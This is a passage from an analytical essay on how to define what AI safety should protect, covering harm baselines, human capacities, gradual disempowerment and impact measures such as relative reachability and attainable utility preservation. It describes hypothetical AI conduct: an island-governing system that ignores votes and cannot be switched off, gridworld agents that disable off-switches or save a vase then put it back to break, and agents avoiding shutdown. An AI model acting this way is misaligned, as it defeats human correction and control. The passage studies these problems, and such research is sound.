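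The hospital could not fill in the table of patients from a clinical trial, because each patient would receive only one of the treatments. The hospital would learn only the total number of survivors under each. If 760 patients would survive under standard care and 800 under treatment 1, treatment 1 could harm anywhere from 0 to 200 patients. It would harm 200 if everyone who died under it would have lived under standard care. To narrow the range, the hospital needs a causal model of how the treatments work. If it doesn't trust its model, it faces the same choice between a best estimate and an upper bound as the builders of the composite footbridge.

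*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being, instead of the default action that Richens and colleagues use. In the simplest cases, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level when another action would have left her better off. If the hospital sets the level at survival and could have provided the best care, treatment 1 harms 100 patients. If it sets the level at death, because the disease would have killed those patients untreated, treatment 1 harms nobody. Richens and colleagues object that this definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and can't handle a continuous range of doses, but both definitions require the hospital to choose a default.

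*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies both a baseline and a tolerance to software that narrows an expert's options to a shortlist. The software causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help, for example when the shortlist omits a rare tumour that a radiologist would have recognised. The user sets a limit, α, on how often this may happen on average. But many radiologists ask a colleague about difficult scans, and two radiologists together would get more scans right without the software. The same software could therefore stay within α when compared with one radiologist but exceed it when compared with two.

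## Human capacities that a safe system should leave intact

A radiologist who has used diagnostic software for years may make fewer mistakes with its help but be unable to read a difficult scan alone. Her patients may all be fine, so counting injuries won't reveal the loss. Anyone who writes a safety target still has to decide whether to protect abilities like reading scans unaided. Scholars of national security and ecology faced much the same decision long before AI.

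### Security for whom, resilience to what

In the early 1950s, American politicians defended all kinds of policies in the name of national security. *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), by the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, describes the debates on the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route from the Great Lakes to the Atlantic. Supporters spoke mainly of its value for wartime defence, while some opponents stressed how vulnerable it would be to attack. Wolfers worried that the phrase "national security" let everyone put an attractive label on whatever policy they already favoured.

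For Wolfers, security means some degree of protection for a nation's "values", the things it already has and prizes. Nearly every country wants to protect its independence and territory, but some also protect their citizens' foreign investments, their markets or their rank. A country that acquires a military base to defend its existing possessions then has to defend the base too, and Wolfers notes that this reasoning has no stopping point short of world domination.

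David Baldwin, in *The concept of security* (1997), reworded the definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". His version covers earthquakes, because building codes make damage less likely even though they don't make earthquakes rarer. He holds that specifying whom security is for and which values it protects is enough to define it. To compare policies, a government also has to specify how much security it wants, against which threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. But a "low" probability already requires a limit, so a government can't tell whether it is secure until it decides how much risk it will accept.

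Baldwin also warns against including every value. If security covers all of a state's acquired values, the word means nearly the same as national welfare and no longer helps anyone choose between goals. He suspects that in many quarrels over "redefining" security, both sides use the same concept but disagree about which values to protect and what threatens them. The quarrel over whether "AI safety" includes fair lending looks similar.

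Ecologists faced this problem with *resilience*, the amount of disturbance a system can take before it shifts into a different state controlled by different processes. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argue in *From Metaphor to Measurement* that measuring resilience requires first specifying which state of the system is meant and which disturbances it is resilient to. A lake near farmland can be clear or choked with algae, and both states can be very resilient. A dictatorship can be very resilient too, so the fact that something lasts is no evidence that it is worth preserving.

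The lake also models a loss that builds up unseen. Phosphorus from fertiliser washes into the water and settles in the sediment, where iron binds it as long as there is enough oxygen. If the water gets too rich in phosphorus, algae grow, and their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom. The iron then releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. As phosphorus builds up in the sediment, smaller and smaller disturbances can start this cycle. An inspector who tests only the water's clarity may find nothing wrong until the lake turns green.

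### Safety as the ability to succeed

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who studies accidents, proposes defining safety primarily as an ability. He helped write *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper for EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. The paper uses *Safety-I* for the usual view that as few things as possible should go wrong. Under *Safety-II*, safety is the ability to succeed even as conditions change, and the aim is for as much everyday work as possible to have results that people intended and can accept.

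If one event in 10,000 goes wrong, investigators study that one and ignore the other 9,999. The white paper argues that those 9,999 go right mainly because people adjust their work to the conditions, rather than because they follow instructions exactly. A manager who sees staff only as a source of error may therefore take away the freedom they use to prevent accidents. Because Safety-I measures safety by counting failures, it has nothing to measure when there are none, and continued spending becomes hard to justify.

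Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She objects that "goes right" has no definition, and that more things going right need not mean fewer accidents. A factory can increase its output and give its workers repetitive strain injuries in the process. An airline's chief executive may find late flights acceptable if they save fuel, but the passengers may not. Studying successes can also mislead, because a shift that ends well might have ended in an accident under slightly different conditions. She agrees that flexibility matters, but wants engineers to design it into the whole system instead of relying on operators to provide it.

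She is right about the wording, because someone has to say which outcomes are acceptable, and that is the same decision as listing the losses. Her charge that Safety-II neglects accidents is less fair to the white paper, which presents the two views as complementary and predicts that most existing methods will continue to be used. The charge better fits a later book by Hollnagel. She quotes him as saying there that efforts to make everything go well should replace efforts to stop things going wrong. But she doesn't refute his claim that people's ability to adapt prevents accidents, which gives even an engineer who cares only about accidents a reason to protect that ability.

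### An island that is well looked after

Suppose an AI system runs an island of 50,000 people. It grows the food, staffs the hospitals and settles disputes. The islanders live to 90 on average, and most say they are happy. They still elect a council, but the system ignores any vote that would change how it governs, and nobody can switch it off.

This system is extremely safe if the target lists only death, illness and misery, but unsafe if the target also lists self-government, because the islanders are certain to lose their ability to change who rules them and how. Both verdicts rest on the same facts, as they did for the city choosing how to run its power supply.

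Even someone who cares only about health has a reason to put self-government on the list. Suppose the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting to do serious damage, or nearly 10% over a century. If islanders with working political control would notice and reverse nine out of ten such failures, the chance of lasting damage would be about 1%. But if somebody could prove that the system would never do damage, this reason would disappear, and only a person who valued self-government for its own sake would still call the system unsafe.

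The islanders' happiness is weak evidence that they have lost nothing. People who can't change their circumstances often stop wanting to, which is one reason the economist Amartya Sen gives for not judging people's lives by how satisfied they say they are.

The islanders lost self-government if the system replaced an elected government, but not if it replaced a dictator. In the second case, they had no acquired value to protect, in Wolfers's terms. Their grandchildren will never have had self-government in either case, so a target that counts them as harmed needs a baseline of what they could have had, not what they had before.

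### A fixed list or an open one

Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum both use people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, to judge how well they live. They disagree about whether to list the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), argues that the approach can support a conception of social justice only if it specifies a definite set to protect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she derives her list from the requirements of human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee each item to everyone up to a threshold. The island fails Nussbaum's standard because her list includes control over one's environment, which covers taking part in political choices.

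Sen has offered many examples of valuable capabilities but no fixed list. He thinks a study of poverty and an assessment of human rights may need different lists, and that people should choose and weigh the items through public discussion. He also thinks a list fixed now couldn't reflect what people learn later.

A safety engineer might prefer Nussbaum's method because it provides a list, drawn up before the system exists, against which to test the system. It also allows outsiders to criticise a community that has agreed to leave someone out, as when the men of a village decide that women don't need to read. Its weakness is that a philosopher will tell an islander who sincerely prefers good rule to self-rule that she is missing something. Nussbaum can reply that the list protects only the option of self-rule, so an islander with a vote may stay at home on election day.

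Sen's method has a different difficulty on the island. The islanders can discuss the list, but they can't act on their conclusions. If an earlier generation gave up self-government after a long and fair debate, nobody can reopen the question. Anyone who wants the public to choose the list through discussion must therefore protect people's ability to discuss and revise it, whatever else the list includes. Sen's open method thus starts with a short list of its own, though many people with different values could accept it.

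### Humanity's potential

Some writers on existential risk aim to protect long-term potential in general instead of a list of capacities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a shorter definition, in which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

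If the whole world became like the island and could never change back, Bostrom and Ord could both call it an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived to 90.

Critics object that "potential" implies a particular ideal of the future. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that influential work in the field rests on a techno-utopian vision that most people may not share. Bostrom's own categories support the objection. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature achievable. Someone who hopes her descendants will live as farmers for a million years would not call this outcome a catastrophe.

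Ord's version is more open, since he explains potential in terms of the futures that remain possible for us, and people can want to keep futures open without agreeing on which is best. But he also describes "desired dystopias", bad futures that most people would welcome, such as a world that forever renounces new technology. Anyone who calls such a world a catastrophe has to judge that the lost futures were better than the one people chose.

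Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure humanity's potential, and the choice matters a great deal. One option he mentions is the value of the best future still available. By that measure, humanity would lose no potential if its chance of reaching the best future fell from one in two to one in a billion. Another option accounts for how hard each future is to reach, and by that measure humanity would lose nearly all its potential. Both options require a ranking of futures. "Preserve humanity's potential" therefore leaves much of what is to be protected undefined, though everyone can agree that extinction would destroy that potential.

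### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could cause people to gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a hostile machine or any single transformative advance in AI.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. A government needs citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, and a company needs staff and customers. People can strike, emigrate or refuse to buy, which gives them influence even where their votes count for little. If AI systems do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. Each employer who replaces a department with AI may be acting sensibly, since competitors will do the same.

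Losses in one area can make losses in another more likely. Companies that earn their money from AI can spend it on lobbying for rules that favour AI, and citizens who get their news and advice from AI systems may not press for different rules. Political scientists have found a partial parallel in states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them, though researchers dispute how far oil revenue is the cause.

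*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the gradual loss of control in terms similar to the lake example. Smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the pathway it models, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. Hunger counts as harm on any list, so a target that covers only bodily harm would eventually catch that outcome, but it would miss the island example, where everyone has enough to eat.

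The argument rests on a series of plausible steps rather than on measurement, and some of those steps could fail. For example, a legislature could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, and citizens could keep their votes and use them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can avoid the danger, but only with substantial research, regulation and international coordination.

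A developer can't rule out this kind of loss by testing one model, because no single model causes it. *Dimensional Characterization* says much of the work comes later, in how societies integrate AI and provide for people. A safety target for a single system could still cover a small part of the problem, for example by requiring any hospital that uses the system to keep enough staff to run without it.

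### Making human power the objective

Some researchers would make protecting human capacities one of the AI system's own goals. Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued in *Intent-Aligned AI Systems Deplete Human Agency* (2023) that a system that does what people intend can still weaken their ability to form and pursue their own intentions. An assistant that always recommends the best restaurant, for example, may leave its user unable to choose one. They propose preserving people's long-term agency as a more robust standard than obeying their intent.

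Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham turned a similar idea into a formula in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They treat power as the ability to pursue many different goals. In outline, the AI system considers every goal *g* that a person *h* might have and estimates her chance of achieving it, allowing for her limited foresight and for how other people usually behave. Her power is then

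*X*(*h*) = Σ P(*h* achieves *g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals. The system combines everybody's power into a single score,

*U* = −(Σ 1/*X*(*h*)^ξ)^η,

where this sum runs over all the people, and favours actions that lead to higher scores now and later. (It does so "softly", which means that it leans towards the better actions without always taking the one with the top score.)

The system doesn't need information about what anyone actually wants, which is an advantage over a system that has to infer it. But somebody has to choose the exponents, including ζ, which determines how much reliability counts. If ζ is 2, an islander who is certain to achieve one goal has a power of 1, while one with a 60% chance at each of two goals has a power of 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. If ζ were 1, the second islander would have more power, at 1.2.

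The exponent ξ sets how much inequality matters, and η affects how the system weighs bad moments against good ones. Even with both at 1, the formula gives more weight to people with little power. A policy that gives two islanders powers of 4 and 1 scores −(1/4 + 1/1) = −1.25. A policy that gives each of them a power of 2 scores −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1, so the system would choose it even though the total power is 4 instead of 5.

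The choice that matters most is which goals to include and how finely to divide them. Suppose each islander has 999 private goals, such as visiting a particular beach, and one political goal, changing the government. Making the political goal impossible lowers her power by at most 1. With ζ at 2, raising her chance at each private goal from 90% to 91% adds about 18. The system would then gain by governing the island without consent, as long as it also made the private goals that much easier to achieve, for example by improving the buses.

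Heitzig and Potham could answer that their measure includes long-term effects, and that people who can't change their government will eventually fail at many private goals too. But this is the argument from fallibility again, and it would not apply on an island where the system never fails. A designer who values self-government for its own sake would have to give the political goal more weight. Heitzig and Potham say only that softly maximising a suitable measure of this kind might be safer than giving an AI system an ordinary utility function to maximise, and they support this with small worked examples, not tests on a deployed system.

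### Doctors who lose a skill

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues measured doctors' unaided performance in colonoscopy before and after AI entered their work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Four clinics in Poland had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software.

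The researchers looked back at examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The 19 doctors were experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

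The study can't show that the software caused the drop, because the clinics didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to it. The workload also grew. The number of examinations, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 in the same length of time, and hurried doctors may miss more. Doctors who were using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. That suggests that something other than lost skill, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection rates both with and without the software. The result is a good reason to run a longer study with a comparison group of doctors who never use the software, but it is too weak to support an estimate of how fast doctors lose their skill.

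Even if such a study confirmed the effect, whether the clinics had harmed anybody would still depend on what they wanted to protect. Suppose doctors at a clinic found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had the software, and now find them in 34% with it and 22% without it. If the software works in more than half of all examinations, the clinic finds more adenomas than before. If patients' health is all that matters, the loss of skill is then acceptable on average, although patients examined when the software is down are less likely to have an adenoma found than they once were.

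People have given up many skills without regret. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and hardly anyone thinks pocket calculators harmed them, since calculators are cheap, work almost everywhere and rarely all fail together. The US Naval Academy also stopped teaching navigation by the stars, which officers did not ordinarily need. But it brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

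Skills that people need to check or take over from an automated system have a stronger claim to protection than skills the system has simply made unnecessary. EUROCONTROL quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they can't think how to automate. Those tasks are often the hard ones, and the operator will have had little practice at them. It also matters whether anyone could relearn the skill in time. A clinic can take a few months to retrain a doctor who has become careless, but if no living doctor in a country had ever worked without the software, nobody there could teach the skill.

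Some people also value a skill for itself, as a pianist does when she learns a piece she could hear played perfectly on a recording. If she comes to prefer recordings and stops practising, that is her own choice. But if her conservatory closes its piano department because recordings are cheaper, students who wanted to learn lose an opportunity they didn't choose to give up.

The usual before-and-after comparison does not work for trainees who use the software from their first day. They never acquire the unaided skill, so their records will show no decline. To detect this loss, a clinic has to compare them with trainees who learned without the software, and then decide whether that group is the right baseline.

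## Impact measures: safety without human values

An *impact measure* is a formula that penalises an AI agent for changing the world, or what anyone can achieve in it, more than its task needs. Some AI researchers have hoped to use impact measures to make agents safe without listing everything to protect, such as the unaided skill of a clinic's trainees. They reasoned that an agent that changes little beyond what its task requires probably won't destroy anything people care about, whatever that turns out to be.

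The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. If the designers reward it only for speed, it will go straight through the vase. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then need others for lamps, sleeping cats and everything else the robot might meet. With a good impact measure, the robot would go round the vase without needing a specific penalty for breaking it.

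In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many imagined catastrophes are side effects on a huge scale. For example, an AI system might turn the Earth into paperclips because its goal was to make as many as possible. Human values are complicated, she said, and "low impact" might be easier to specify. Alexander Turner, who developed another impact measure, kept human values out of it because he wanted a backup in case an AI system learned the wrong values. A backup that relied on the same learning could fail at the same time.

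### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure based on which states of the world an agent can still reach. A state is one complete arrangement of everything in the agent's description of its surroundings, such as "robot by the door, vase intact". The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

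*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of γ^*N* that the agent can achieve,

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ is exactly 1, *R* is just the agent's best chance of ever getting from *x* to *y*.

The measure then compares the current state *x* with a baseline state *b*, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over the set *S* of all states:

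*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0).

The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β*d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the robot can stand on any of ten squares, and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. With γ at 1, a robot that goes round the vase can still reach all 20. A robot that breaks it can never again reach the ten states with an intact vase, so *d* is 10/20, or 0.5. Say the designers give 50 points for crossing the room and take away 1 for each step. The straight route takes four steps and the detour six, and the designers charge the penalty once:

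| β | Straight through the vase | Round the vase | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 − 0.5 = 45.5 | 44 | Breaks the vase |
| 10 | 46 − 5 = 41 | 44 | Goes round |

The robot goes around the vase whenever β is above 4. Krakovna and colleagues didn't forbid irreversible changes outright, because a robot under that rule could never make an omelette. If an omelette is worth 50 points and breaking the eggs also gives a *d* of 0.5, the robot will make it as long as β is below 100. With β between 4 and 100, the robot therefore avoids breaking the vase but still makes the omelette.

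They tested the measure in *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Scores ran from 0 for getting the box stuck to 1 for the best safe behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did one with a simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable. The simpler penalty is the same for both routes, because either way the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. The agent with relative reachability scored close to 1, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable than a box at the side.

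For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β, the penalty's strength, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The experiment shows that some strength worked, but not that anyone could have found it without knowing which outcome people preferred.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of *auxiliary goals* besides its real task. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

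penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for the task, λ is the strength of the penalty and the scale is the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). Dividing by the scale stops the result from depending on the units in which the designers score the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the robot beside the vase has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the window:

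| Next step | Flowers | Window | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Through the vase | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Round the vase | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.1 |

With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, breaking the vase costs about 0.40 and going round costs about 0.07.

The penalty also counts improvements, such as the robot's better position for reaching the window. Counting them discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch, which was Turner and colleagues' concern. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that people are about to turn off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

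Their most striking claim is that the auxiliary goals can be random. They drew 30 of them by giving each state random scores between 0 and 1, and in their tests as few as five were enough. They compared the method with relative reachability and with an ordinary agent in five gridworlds:

| Behaviour to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
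| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table overstates the new measure's advantage. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and counted improvements. Their successful agent also had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. Still, the successful agent avoided pushing the crate into the corner even though it had no instructions about crates.

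### What the designers still choose

Random goals are goals about states, so somebody still has to decide what a state includes, even if nobody lists the things to protect. If the robot's description of the room leaves out the vase, every random goal gets the same score whether or not the vase is broken, and the robot can break it without penalty. If the description recorded the position of every air molecule, any movement would be practically irreversible. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said she wanted the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that matter to people. Choosing such a description requires knowing something about what matters to people.

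Suppose a child has made a chalk drawing on the floor that nobody could redo. The robot can go through the vase in four steps, over the drawing in five, or round both in eight. Under relative reachability, with the same points as before, its choice depends on the description, the weights and β:

| Description includes | Weights | β | Through the vase | Over the drawing | Round both | Robot's route |
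|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Equal | 10 | 41 | 45 | 42 | Over the drawing |
| Vase and drawing | Equal | 10 | 41 | 40 | 42 | Round both |
| Vase and drawing | Equal | 5 | 43.5 | 42.5 | 42 | Through the vase |
| Vase and drawing | States with an intact vase count triple | 5 | 42.25 | 42.5 | 42 | Over the drawing |

The description and the weights determine which capacities are protected, as do the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation. Equal weights are also a choice. Under them, ruining a chalk drawing counts exactly as much as ruining a Ming vase, because either makes half the states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states much more than others.

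A measure that ignores such differences can make things worse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) imagines an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system will choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it leaves the danger of toxic waste. The designers have to tell the system that poison is worse than oxygen.

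The strength of the penalty, β or λ, sets how much change the designers will tolerate for a given reward, whereas a risk tolerance sets a limit that holds whatever the reward. If somebody offers the robot 5,000 extra points for crossing in four steps, it will break the vase at every penalty strength in the table. Under an impact measure, a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of damage, as in a cost-benefit analysis, while under the definition with blanks to fill in, being useful can't make a system safe.

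Krakovna suggests starting with a high penalty weight β and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In the vase and omelette example, an engineer who tried a β of 200 and then 2 would skip every value that works, because the robot wouldn't cook at 200 and would break vases at 2. Smaller steps would help, but the engineer can't know how small they have to be without knowing where the harm begins.

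### Compared with doing nothing

An impact measure also needs a baseline. An agent with the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent starts, may try to stop the world from changing. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that used relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, so that the states in which nobody has eaten it stayed reachable.

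The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But this baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to save something. In another gridworld, the designers reward the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Some agents with this baseline saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

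Turner and colleagues prevent this with the *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in their revised paper, but by 2021 Krakovna had changed her mind. Her counterexample is a robot that must open the front door to go out and buy food. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the robot is penalized for closing it, even though wind or burglars may get in.

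In both cases the robot can undo something it has done. People want it to shut the door but not to put the vase back on the belt, because the point of the task was to keep the vase intact, not to leave the door open. Krakovna suggested that the reward for the task could require the vase to stay intact. This is easy enough for a vase, but if an AI system found a cure for cancer, its designers would have to say which of the millions of resulting changes belonged to the task.

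Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with inaction as the baseline, this agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest that the baseline could be following the road instead. Lindner and colleagues also say the baseline should be a safe policy, possibly one designed by experts. But to design a safe driving policy, an expert must already have decided which dangers on the road are acceptable.

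### Shah's conjecture

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a better formula might not resolve these difficulties. He conjectured that no impact measure can be at once independent of human values, safe against every catastrophe, and useful. He said that he hadn't proved this and that his argument wasn't strong enough to convince everyone.

A penalty can easily satisfy the first two conditions without the third. Suppose the best an agent can do at its task is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and its designers subtract 2 whenever it acts. Every action then scores at most −1, so the agent always does nothing. The penalty contains no information about human values, and the agent can't cause a catastrophe by acting, but it can't do any work either. Attainable utility preservation behaves much like this when λ is above 1. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, finishing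 the task ended the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so success was worth only 1 − λ and the agent never finished the task.

Shah expects every measure to fail somewhere because the same physical event can be harmless to people with one set of values and terrible to people with another. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, hardly anyone thought it a disaster. It would have been one if people had valued human superiority at games above nearly everything else. A measure that doesn't depend on human values has to treat both cases alike, so it must either forbid a useful program in the first case or permit a catastrophe in the second.

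Turner replied that human goals aren't like that. In his view, real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, but a program that wins at Go doesn't, since people can always switch it off. This is plausible, but it relies on a fact about what people value. A designer who chooses a measure because it suits human goals has used some knowledge of those goals, even if the formula doesn't include them. That knowledge is modest, though, and people who disagree about much else could accept it.

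Turner also pointed out that nobody had yet described a catastrophic plan that his measure would count as low-impact, though he allowed that one might exist. He thought claims about all possible measures needed much stronger support, because people easily confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". Researchers had recently solved several seemingly impossible problems with impact measures, and he had spent only two months on his own proposal. He didn't claim it was ready for very capable AI systems.

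Shah thought that if a formula didn't capture the idea of a catastrophe, a bad case probably existed even though no one had found one. But he accepted that he had put his claim too strongly. He restated it as a reason for caution, saying that anyone who proposes a measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

The discussion produced one possible counterexample. Turner conceded that his measure would not stop an agent from creating suffering minds inside its own computations, and he set this aside as a separate problem. If such suffering counts as a catastrophe, it is a catastrophe with low impact by his measure. A more ordinary example is an agent that causes someone an hour of agony but leaves him healthy and with no memory of it. This may hardly change what anyone can achieve afterwards.

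Many agents that each change very little might also cause a catastrophe together. Turner hoped a good measure would keep the combined impact of several agents within the sum of their separate allowances. But a million small allowances can add up to a large impact, and people could gradually lose influence over their institutions, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, without any single agent exceeding its allowance.

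The two also disagreed about whether Turner's measure was independent of values. Being switched off would change an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, so an agent with this penalty tends to avoid actions that would make people switch it off. Turner saw this as an advantage because nobody has to teach the agent what people value. Shah replied that a measure relying heavily on people's approval is no longer independent of their values. He seems right, because the agent would behave differently among people who objected to different things. The safeguard would also disappear anywhere nobody could switch the agent off.

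Krakovna later sided with Shah, saying on AXRP that she "pretty much" agreed that a useful impact measure can't be neutral about values. She mentioned researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, though she wasn't sure how much she liked the example. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the loss may matter, and only information about people's preferences can distinguish the two cases. She didn't think neutrality was very important, because designers can put preferences into the description of states or the weights.

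If designers have to learn people's preferences anyway, they may not need an impact measure. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but suggested that a separate penalty for impact might be easier for people to inspect than one large formula for everything they value.

Turner also changed his view, though he didn't concede the conjecture. His 2018 list of requirements for impact measures included independence from values. By Shah's count, the penalty for doing anything at all met nearly every requirement, because none of them required the agent to be able to do its job. Turner later wrote that he no longer endorsed the list for grading measures, although he thought Shah's three conditions were about right. He preferred to ask which designs leave people able to get what they want after they have given an AI system the wrong goal. An agent can take that ability away by making what they want impossible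 or by preventing them from correcting it. This aim is easier to defend than neutrality, but it protects particular human abilities, much as a target that lists self-government does.

### Later work

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues derived a measure much like relative reachability from the idea that people will want an agent to do other tasks later in the same place. On this account, breaking a vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it. The designers still have to choose which future tasks to consider. That year, Turner and two colleagues extended attainable utility preservation to more complex simulated worlds, including one called SafeLife. In her interview, Krakovna called the SafeLife results encouraging but said nobody had yet done the basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room with furniture. Turner also included the method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking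 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from chosen evaluators and adjusts the penalty's strength to keep the rate of bad outcomes within a limit the user sets.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for unwanted changes rather than penalising those changes in training. One exception is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studied agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the rate of harm in the favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced how often the agents granted favours, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less. The researchers had also specified which loss the penalty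 should count, a step the original impact measures were meant to make unnecessary.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals, although their instructions never mention the animals. As with the vase, the agent has to notice for itself that something is worth sparing. But the designers decided that dead animals count as a loss, and someone who disagreed could see a high score as evidence of wasted fuel.

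## Minimal definitions: survival, boundaries and shared agreement

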